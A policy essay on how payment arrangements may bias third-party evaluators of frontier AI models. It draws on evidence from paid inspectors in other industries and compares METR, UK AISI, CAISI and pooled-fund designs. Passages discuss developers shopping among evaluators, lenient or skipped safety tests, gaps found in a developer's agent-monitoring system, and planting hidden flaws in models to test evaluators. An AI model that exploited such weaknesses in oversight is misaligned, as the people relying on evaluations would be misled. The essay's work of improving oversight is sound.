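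A large firm has some protection that a small nonprofit lacks. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over the five years, and the firm has some 9,000 clients who might care about its integrity. But the managers who run the Anthropic contract may depend on it much more than the company does. Tech Policy Press argues that consulting fees led Arthur Andersen, also a large firm, to overlook signs of fraud at Enron. Researchers have measured bias among paid inspectors in other industries but not among AI evaluators, so the size of the effect here is a matter of judgement.

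Many of the problems in the two sets of agreements arise because the developer can choose the evaluator, limit what it sees and decline to invite it back. The developer keeps these powers even if the evaluator refuses payment, as METR's narrower scope at OpenAI suggests. A developer could pay and still give up much of this power by committing the money for several years, agreeing not to cancel because of a finding, and letting someone else choose the evaluator.

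## Evidence from other industries on inspectors paid by the inspected

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator ran a two-year trial in which some factories no longer chose and paid their own inspectors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so other differences between them are unlikely to explain the results. Most of the evidence from credit ratings, vehicle testing and accounting does not come from random assignment.

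### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires a certified private auditor, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules appear strict, since a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator can decertify an auditor that files false reports.

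Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800 to carry out. Some said a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The new system applied to 233 of them, and the other 240 kept the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. They paid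 the more accurate half about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% had levels between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges' back-checks of these plants found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this share by about 80%, to around 5%.

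Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old. This is strong evidence that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was likely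 to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform had a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the gains could shrink over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Why the trial can't say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees, back-checks and pay for accuracy. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately and get useful estimates.

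They also had reasons to think that some parts would fail alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business despite the back-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. These arguments are sensible, but the trial didn't test them.

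When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus had a separate effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. At plants in the old system, where auditors had not previously expected to be checked, those who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately.

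The central pool is the part of the trial most relevant to who should pay for AI testing, but the trial provides limited evidence about it. The pool held money raised for the study, so plants in the new system got their audits free. The trial therefore does not show how they would have responded to a compulsory levy. It also does not show whether a central pool would have improved reporting if plants had still been able to choose their auditors.

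### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's and S&P used to charge investors for their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P made the change, after which S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a good rating.

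In a 2011 summary under the same title, the researchers estimated the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category. The higher rating reduced the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The effect is much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat, perhaps because investors could see both agencies' ratings of the same bond and later learn whether the company defaulted.

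The increase alone doesn't show that ratings got worse, since S&P may have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues this, finding that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting default than agencies paid by investors, and that their more optimistic ratings were followed by higher profits for the issuers. It proposes that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to private information.

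Both studies could be right. An agency with better information could rank bonds more accurately and still rate them all slightly too high. This bias matters less to an investor comparing two bonds than to a regulator that lets banks hold any bond above a certain grade. Similarly, a small bias in an AI model's score may not change how the model compares with others, but it could move the model to the safe side of a developer's danger threshold.

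Long relationships between firms and credit rating agencies seem to make ratings more generous. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms that had been with an agency longer got better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. Investors also wanted a discount on these firms' bonds, which suggests that they didn't fully trust the ratings. This evidence is observational, but it is directly relevant to evaluators that hope to test a developer's next model.

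Bias can also vary within a credit rating agency. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on complex debt securities, which found that an agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the team closer to its business. It may therefore be worth separating some of an AI evaluator's assessors from its business side, provided that those assessors have the final say.

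Charging investors doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want these bonds to have good ratings because the rules then let them hold less capital against the risk. Any payer may prefer a particular result, so having someone other than the company under review pay isn't enough to ensure neutrality.

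### How inflation and shopping work

Economists distinguish two ways customers can get overly favourable ratings. An agency may knowingly report a better grade than its evidence supports (rating inflation), or a customer may obtain several opinions and use the best one (shopping).

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models a credit rating agency paid by the issuers whose investments it rates. The agency sets its fees, then examines an investment and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad. It shows the issuer a proposed rating, which the issuer can buy and publish or reject. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others, called naive in the model, trust whatever rating they see. If the agency inflates a rating and the investment fails, it risks losing future business.

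Suppose a good rating on a bad bond would earn the issuer an extra $1 million if every investor believed it, and the rating agency expects that inflating the rating would cost it $400,000 in future business. If 20% of investors are naive, the rating is worth about $200,000 to the issuer, so the agency would be honest. If 60% are naive, it is worth about $600,000, and the issuer could pay the agency enough to inflate it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings during booms, when investors are less careful and agencies are less likely to be caught.

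In AI evaluation, the equivalent of the naive investor is a customer or official who sees a respected evaluator's name in a system card but doesn't read what the evaluator tested. A developer gains more from a favourable report when more customers and officials do this.

Shopping for ratings can mislead people even if every rating agency is honest. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which agencies always report what they find, but noisier information gives issuers more chances to pick a flattering rating. Suppose an AI model has a serious flaw and each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of missing it. A developer has a 20% chance of getting a clean report if it hires one evaluator, but a 49% chance if it can try up to three and publish only a clean report. If each evaluator has only a 5% chance of missing the flaw, trying three raises the chance of a clean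 report from 5% to 14%.

The same three tests could be very informative if the developer had to publish them all, because with the 20% miss rate, the chance that all three evaluators overlook the flaw is only 0.8%. Hiring more evaluators can therefore make the public much better informed if the developer must publish every result, but much easier to mislead if it can hide some.

Bolton and colleagues find that two competing rating agencies can leave investors worse off than one, if the agencies are equally honest in both cases. The second agency adds information but also gives the issuer another chance to shop for a favorable rating. They cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that corporate bond ratings became friendlier to issuers and less informative as Fitch, a third agency, gained market share.

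Bolton and colleagues propose making issuers pay before they see the rating and making every rating public. Upfront payment removes the agency's reward for a good rating, and publication stops the issuer from hiding a bad one. OpenAI's promise that its payments to assessors don't depend on results addresses only the first problem. An agency that is certain of its fee also has less reason to investigate thoroughly, so back-checks or pay for accuracy may still be needed even with both measures.

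AI developers can also select among versions of their own models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best would have scored about two standard deviations of measurement noise above its true level by luck. (The paper's approximation, √(2 ln N), gives 2.6 for 27 variants, somewhat too high for so few.) The variants presumably differed in quality, so some of the best one's advantage was probably real. A developer could select the luckiest safety result in the same way, although Chatbot Arena itself does not test safety.

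### Emissions tests in New York

Car owners in New York State can choose which licensed private garage tests their vehicle's emissions. Many garages also do repairs, and a driver whose car passes may return for years of profitable work. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more nearby competitors passed cars more often. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the last, and the effect faded after about the sixth.

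Competition probably did make garages more lenient, and the pattern is unlikely to be explained by competitive areas having cleaner cars. Competition increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Garages were less lenient if their customers were unlikely to leave, and those with more competitors were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were particularly lenient.

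The study also shows that when the price of an inspection is fixed, garages can still compete by passing more cars. A fixed fee for AI evaluations would prevent evaluators from cutting their prices below the cost of proper work, but they could still win clients by being lenient. Accenture's consulting work with Anthropic is comparable to a garage's repair business, since either may be worth more than the inspections.

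Bennett and colleagues mention earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed. I would be cautious about applying such figures to AI. A garage can substitute a clean car for a dirty one in minutes, and few people will ever know. An AI evaluator publishes reports under its own name, which many people may examine.

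### Financial auditors and Arthur Andersen

Companies almost everywhere hire and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Many also buy tax advice or consulting from them. Studies of whether these extra fees make auditors more lenient have had mixed results.

In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were more likely to show signs of managing their reported earnings. The same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied financially distressed companies and found no significant link between these fees and whether auditors warned that a company might not survive. Such warnings measure what auditors report more directly than signs of earnings management do, but auditors also have unusually strong reasons to give them, since investors may sue if a company collapses without warning.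 The risk of lawsuits may therefore explain why the second study found no link.

Larger fees don't always lead to softer reports. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found in 2001 that, if anything, the biggest audit firms treated each local office's most important clients more conservatively. They attributed this to the damage a failed audit of a large client would do to the firm's reputation. The finding is the best support in this field for the claim that a large, well-known evaluator can resist pressure from an important client.

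A client that provides only a small share of an auditor's revenue can still influence its work if the people responsible for the account can overrule the firm's experts. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The total was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston office and its partners. In 2001, after complaints from Enron, Andersen took Carl Bass, an internal expert who had objected to some of the company's accounting, off Enron matters.

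After Enron collapsed, a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up auditing public companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The case shows that a scandal can destroy an auditor, but that this risk did not deter Andersen. Andersen's collapse may have made other auditors more careful, although no AI evaluator has yet faced a comparable penalty.

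Investors may also have marked down companies because Andersen audited them. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found that Andersen's other clients lost market value in the days after it admitted shredding Enron documents. Later work by Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree attributed much of that drop to unrelated news. If the market penalty was small, those clients had less reason to insist on an auditor with a strong reputation.

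Reputation has some value even in badly run markets. Duflo and colleagues found that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge higher prices. They also expect auditors to have better incentives in concentrated markets, but add that recent American experience shows concentration is not enough without regulation.

After Enron, Congress created an oversight body for auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, also called for mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Rotation would give auditors less reason to please a client, but each new auditor has to spend time learning how the company works. An AI evaluator needs similar time to get set up with a developer, so assigning it to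 one developer for several models would probably work better than changing evaluators with every release.

### How AI evaluation compares

The table summarises the main differences between these fields and the testing of frontier AI models.

| | Gujarat factories | Bond ratings | Vehicle emissions | Company accounts | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth to check against | Pollution, measured again within weeks | Defaults, often years later | Exhaust readings or onboard computer | Fraud or restatements, if they come to light | Repeatable test scores, but some flaws may never surface |
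| Clients | Hundreds of plants | Many issuers, but few arrangers of mortgage deals | Millions of drivers | Thousands of listed companies | A handful of developers |
| Repeat business | Yearly, for up to three years in a row | With each new bond | Regular tests and repairs | Yearly, often for decades | Several models a year |
| Agreed standards | Legal limits | Each agency's own scale | Legal limits | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Few, often set by the developer |
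| Liability | Decertification, seldom a real threat | Limited, as US courts have often treated ratings as opinions | Loss of licence | Lawsuits and official sanctions | Largely untested |

Evidence from three different industries suggests that evaluators tend to be more lenient when the company under review chooses them and nobody checks their work. This is the finding most likely to apply to AI, since developers have at least as much at stake as a factory or a car owner. The size of the effect doesn't transfer, so the 29% figure from Gujarat should not be read as an estimate of how many AI evaluations are false.

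Leniency would probably take a different form in AI testing too. It cost Gujarat's auditors less to invent a pollution reading than to take one. Inventing a result is riskier for an AI evaluator because the developer may have run the same test and has the model's records. An evaluator could more safely skip a difficult test, put less effort into getting around a safeguard, or describe a worrying result in mild terms. These choices are hard to distinguish from honest decisions made under time pressure.

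Back-checks work well for automated tests, because a second evaluator could rerun the same questions on the same checkpoint and see whether the scores match. They work less well for open-ended attacks on a model, because a second team that finds a flaw the first missed may just be more skilled or lucky.

Paying for accuracy runs into the same difficulty. In Gujarat, back-checks were accurate enough to set auditors' bonuses. An AI evaluator paid to agree with a second opinion might avoid reporting unusual findings, which are sometimes the most valuable. Paying only for agreement on repeatable tests would prevent this, but it would draw effort away from open-ended work.

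The problem is worse in AI than in most of these fields because evaluators have few potential clients. An honest auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant could look for another among hundreds, while an AI evaluator that loses a major developer may have only two or three comparable clients left. The closest parallel is the market for mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Bolton and colleagues cite an official review in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals in a sample, so each was a very important customer of the rating agencies.

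The lack of agreed standards also makes leniency harder to prove. An auditor who reports a reading of 140 when the true figure is 300 has clearly broken a rule, but an AI evaluator that calls a risk "moderate" when a stricter one would call it "high" may just have a different opinion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that many American bills on independent verification acknowledge this lack of standards, so licensing evaluators would not by itself solve the problem.

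AI testing would produce a benefit like Gujarat's fall in pollution only if someone acted on the evaluator's findings. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory or cut off its electricity. An AI developer usually receives the report and decides for itself whether to release the model, so better payment rules could lead to more honest reporting without making the model safer.

The main reason not to dismiss developer payment is the evidence that issuer-paid ratings predicted default better. AI evaluators depend heavily on private information, and a developer may share more with an evaluator it has hired. But METR has obtained deep access without taking money from developers, and a law or contract could require the same access for an evaluator that someone else pays.

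### Direct evidence from AI

No published study appears to have measured whether payment by a developer changes what an AI evaluator finds or reports, though the concern that it does is common. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) doesn't measure bias, but it argues that developers could invest in private evaluators to secure good rankings, and that evaluators should publish a statement of their financial interests.

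*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a computer simulation of evaluator capture that tests whether evaluators' business models make the market more concentrated. Concentration is measured with an index that runs from near 0 for many small competitors to 1 for a monopoly. The index rose by 0.041 when the simulated companies followed fixed rules, a change that could easily be due to chance. It fell by 0.029 when language models ran the companies, but there were only two such runs. The simulation therefore doesn't settle the direction of the effect, and it contains no data on real evaluators.

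Comparing the reports of paid and unpaid evaluators would not be enough to measure bias, because developers may choose different evaluators for different models and an unpaid evaluator may get less access. It would be better to assign the payment arrangement at random, as in Gujarat, and compare each report with a result known to be correct.

Researchers could test whether payment arrangements bias evaluators by training hidden flaws into some models without telling the evaluators which ones. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman that proposes a similar test for supervisors, in which an employer secretly changes conditions at random and checks whether the supervisor reports the change. A missed flaw could reflect poor skill rather than bias, so the best design would have the same evaluators work under both payment arrangements.

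A trial could test whether evaluators pass more flawed models when developers pay them. If payment by developers raised the share of flawed models they passed from 5% to 29%, a difference as large as the one in Gujarat, then by a rough calculation about 40 tests under each payment arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 110 tests under each. Developers don't release enough frontier models for this, but researchers could use smaller models that are cheap to modify and test. The evaluators would have to believe that a real client and future work were at stake, because evaluators who know their answers are being checked have a strong reason to be honest.

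## Evaluators paid by donors or by the state

Donors and governments can pay for testing without seeking future contracts from developers. They also have a reason to pay that developers lack, because much of the benefit of a test goes to people who did not commission it.

### Why testing is partly a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from benefiting. A published warning about an AI model fits this definition well. Banks, hospitals and rival developers can all act on it, and if the developer fixes the flaw, even people who have never heard of the evaluator are safer. Developers do some testing anyway because it also benefits them, for example through a better product and more trusting customers.

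Suppose a report costs $200,000 to produce and is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 businesses. Together they would gain $1 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. The evaluator could sell the report to subscribers, but that would keep it from everyone else without saving any money, since an extra reader costs nothing. A donor or government that pays for the whole report and publishes it avoids the problem. Similarly, METR says it publishes its work so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions, and it argues that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence.

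If a donor covers the direct costs in the four-week budget, the developer still has to pay $121,000 of the $314,500. The donation does not reduce what the developer loses by waiting. In the earlier example of a test that would prevent $20 million of harm to outsiders, the developer gains $10 million from the test and loses $12 million from the delay, so it would refuse even a free test. A donor would have to pay the developer $2 million to wait, which would be an odd use of charitable money.

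Donors can also pay for tests that no developer would commission. METR's *Featured Research* lists three reports from 2025 on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all done without the companies' involvement. METR did not need permission because the models' weights were public, but this also means that such tests usually come after release.

### METR's money

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, including executives, or donations made at their direction. It also takes no compensation for assessing risks, work in which it includes its 2026 inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI therefore got an outside account of a serious failure without paying METR for it.

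The policy used to be looser: METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from developers' employees within limits. For example, it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding. She also said that free access to models created a conflicting incentive, since several developers provided it for METR's general research even when no evaluation was under way.

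METR still depends on developers for what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It doesn't give their value, but with the larger token allowance in the four-week budget, free tokens would cover about three quarters of the direct costs. Getting tokens from several developers makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but it can't use another developer's tokens to test Claude.

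METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In October of that year, the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its own share at about $17 million. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles this to an annual $142 million, but donors often spread commitments over several years, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of METR's yearly income.

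METR gets some of its money from governments. It lists UK AISI among its funders and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

Some nonprofit evaluators set different limits on funding than METR does. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was donated without conditions, and Transluce says it has not yet done any paid evaluations. But if those holdings include Anthropic shares, a report that hurt the company would also reduce how much the donors could give. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the percentages, which few evaluators do.

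METR refuses fees from AI companies but still gets inside access to them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

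Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR was the only one in the top tier at the time. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, had not yet reached that tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of Anthropic's stated criteria is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this criterion more easily than the operational part, since its team works in Anthropic's office, on Anthropic's machines.

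### The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnes worked at the last two. Several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. METR's critics, including David Sacks, doubt that an organisation with these ties can judge Anthropic neutrally.

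The writer Kevin Bass made a more specific accusation in September 2026. He claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic stake helps to fund two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos reported the claim without checking it. The stake is real, and Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Moskovitz says they get no personal benefit from it. The rest of the claim is much less certain. The head of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to his organisation, and Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't mention Anthropic, although it groups private investments together. METR's published list of supporters names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors are hard to trace.

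METR has a better-documented tie to Anthropic through donations it received on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR's ban covers money from developers and their employees but doesn't mention developers' investors.

METR responds to such concerns with a conflict-of-interest policy. It calls accurate and impartial assessment its highest priority and promises to disclose in each report any conflict it could not remove. In March 2026, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and it later did much the same at OpenAI. Simple favouritism doesn't easily explain these findings, but they don't show what a less friendly evaluator would have found.

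Donors probably have more influence over which evaluators exist than over any one report. People who believe that AI could be catastrophic, and that Anthropic is the most responsible developer, will tend to fund evaluators who share those views, without needing to give them instructions. METR's newer supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, whose much broader interests make it less dependent on one outlook. Former employees of AI developers are a harder problem because they are often the people best able to do the work. Paul Christiano, who ran the research centre where METR began, used to work at OpenAI and now heads AI safety at CAISI.

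### The British and American institutes

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. If that comparison uses the same $10 million, UK AISI has a little under $60 million a year.

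A bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at a separate House hearing the following month that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested hiring them for limited terms.

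The difference in resources seems to affect the results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. However, developers write those cards, and OpenAI has elsewhere credited CAISI with improving OpenAI's systems.

Developers voluntarily give both institutes access to unreleased models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that covered testing before and after release. It is unclear whether either institute pays for the tokens it uses. Neither has the power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

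CAISI's main difficulty in 2026 has been its own government. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also made CAISI take down a notice about planned work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. By November CAISI still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

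A secret assessment may still help the government protect the public, but customers, researchers and other developers learn nothing from it. Now that publication has stopped, American taxpayers are paying for much less of a public good than before.

In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. But Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions, and that its tests seem to have had little effect on them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has talked to officials about preserving CAISI's role. OpenAI may respect CAISI's expertise, or it may prefer a civilian tester to security agencies that might be quicker to stop a release.

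### Scale AI as the government's tester

In February 2025 the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tried to increase its capacity by authorising an outside evaluator to test models on its behalf. The first it chose was Scale AI, which mainly sells training data to AI developers, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale would design the tests together, and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could have its model tested once and share the results with safety institutes around the world.

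Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and probably wouldn't meet demand. That is a reasonable argument for delegating, especially for an institute with $10 million a year. But the tests were to cover subjects like mathematics, reasoning and coding, not the dangerous capabilities that most concern governments. Sharing results was also optional, so developers could withhold bad ones. Neither announcement gave a price or made clear who would pay. If developers paid, this would have been ordinary developer-funded testing under the government's name.

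In June 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The same month, the administration renamed the institute, dropping "safety" from its title (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). It is unclear whether any developer ever tested a model under the arrangement. Even if the arrangement formally survived, Meta's rivals would have had good reason not to give unreleased models to a company in which Meta held such a large stake. A government that delegates testing should therefore be able to end the contract if a developer buys a stake in the evaluator.

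### How the three compare

| | METR, funded by donors | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | No fees or employee donations, but free tokens and some donors with ties to Anthropic | Public money, but relies on developers for access | Public money, but exposed to the White House's quarrels with developers |
| Capacity | Growing quickly, but publishes few tests of individual models | The largest of the two institutes, with a strong record of finding flaws | Small budget and trouble hiring |
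| Continuity of money | Large commitments that donors may not renew | Depends on government spending plans | Flat for three years, with no permanent basis in law yet |
| Power to insist on access | None | None | None of its own, though the wider government can block a release |

METR raised as much in six months as CAISI receives in seven years, but more funding doesn't necessarily mean more tests of new models. METR lists two evaluations of newly released models in 2026 as of early November (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5), compared with six reports in 2025 on models tested with their developers' cooperation. It has put more of its effort into reviewing companies' own risk reports and testing their monitoring systems. This fits its view, set out in January 2025, that a model can be dangerous before its release. A donor who wants every major release tested would have to find another evaluator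 or pay METR specifically for that.

Reviews also take time. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. That pace is quick for research but slow for developers who release several models a year.

If CAISI did no other work, its $10 million would cover the direct costs of about 50 of the four-week evaluations budgeted earlier, or about 17 with the larger token allowance. So even CAISI, the smallest of the three, could test most major American releases at a basic level, as long as it could hire the staff and developers gave it access to their models. An annual budget of $100 million would make sense if Congress also expects CAISI to test safeguards in depth, build new tests and investigate incidents.

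Neither METR nor the two institutes can force a developer to give them access. METR can refuse to endorse a weak assessment, but this matters only while developers value its endorsement. The institutes can offer developers things METR can't, such as classified knowledge of threats and some goodwill from the government.

### Whether free testing subsidises developers

Donations to METR do subsidize Anthropic in the plain sense. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, so it is clearly willing to pay for this kind of work, and it gets METR's for nothing beyond the cost of access. The saving hardly matters to Anthropic, since all of METR's new funding commitments total less than 0.01% of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May 2026. The money matters far more to the donors, who could have spent it on something that no AI company would ever pay for.

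As in the bargaining example, a donation saves the developer money only if the developer would otherwise have paid for the test. At the same company, METR can do both work that the developer would otherwise have paid for and work that it would not. Security firms normally charge for finding holes in a developer's monitoring system, and the developer benefits directly from that work. An independent judgement of whether the developer's risk report is sound mainly serves outsiders, and it would be less convincing if the developer had paid for it.

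Developers also push up the cost of the testing they get free. elizabethbarnes explained that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies, and that the pay those companies offer limits how fast it can grow. If competition for staff raised each evaluator's salary and overheads from $250,000 to $500,000 a year, the staff bill for the four-week test would rise from $77,000 to $154,000, and the donor would get no more testing for the extra money.

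Charging the developer a fee would end the subsidy, but METR would lose the independence that makes its reports valuable. A government institute could charge with less risk to its independence, provided that the fee went to the treasury and the institute's budget didn't depend on pleasing developers. A levy on all developers would also raise money from companies that refused outside testing.

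## Pooled fees, assigned evaluators, licences and insurance

A levy would raise the money for testing, but somebody would still have to choose the evaluator, set its fee and decide who reads the report. The table compares four designs. The licence column follows the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law. The other three columns describe how each design would most naturally work.

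| | Pooled fund | Assignment by the state | Licensed verifiers | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers, perhaps with donors or the state | Developers, directly or through a levy | The developer | The developer, through its premium |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The fund | State officials, or a lottery they run | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The insurer |
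| Who sets the fee | The fund | The state | The two sides, by bargaining | The insurer |
| Who sees the report | Whoever the fund's rules name | The state and the developer | The state and the developer at once, then the public with redactions | The insurer, and perhaps the developer |
| Main weakness | Large contributors may threaten to leave | There may be too few evaluators to choose from | Lenient verifiers may attract more clients | A catastrophe could cost more than the insurer owns |

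### A common fund for evaluations

In a July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into the fund. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large listed American company pays its financial auditors.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, choose one for each job and pay the fee. Assessors would rotate after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference by a developer.

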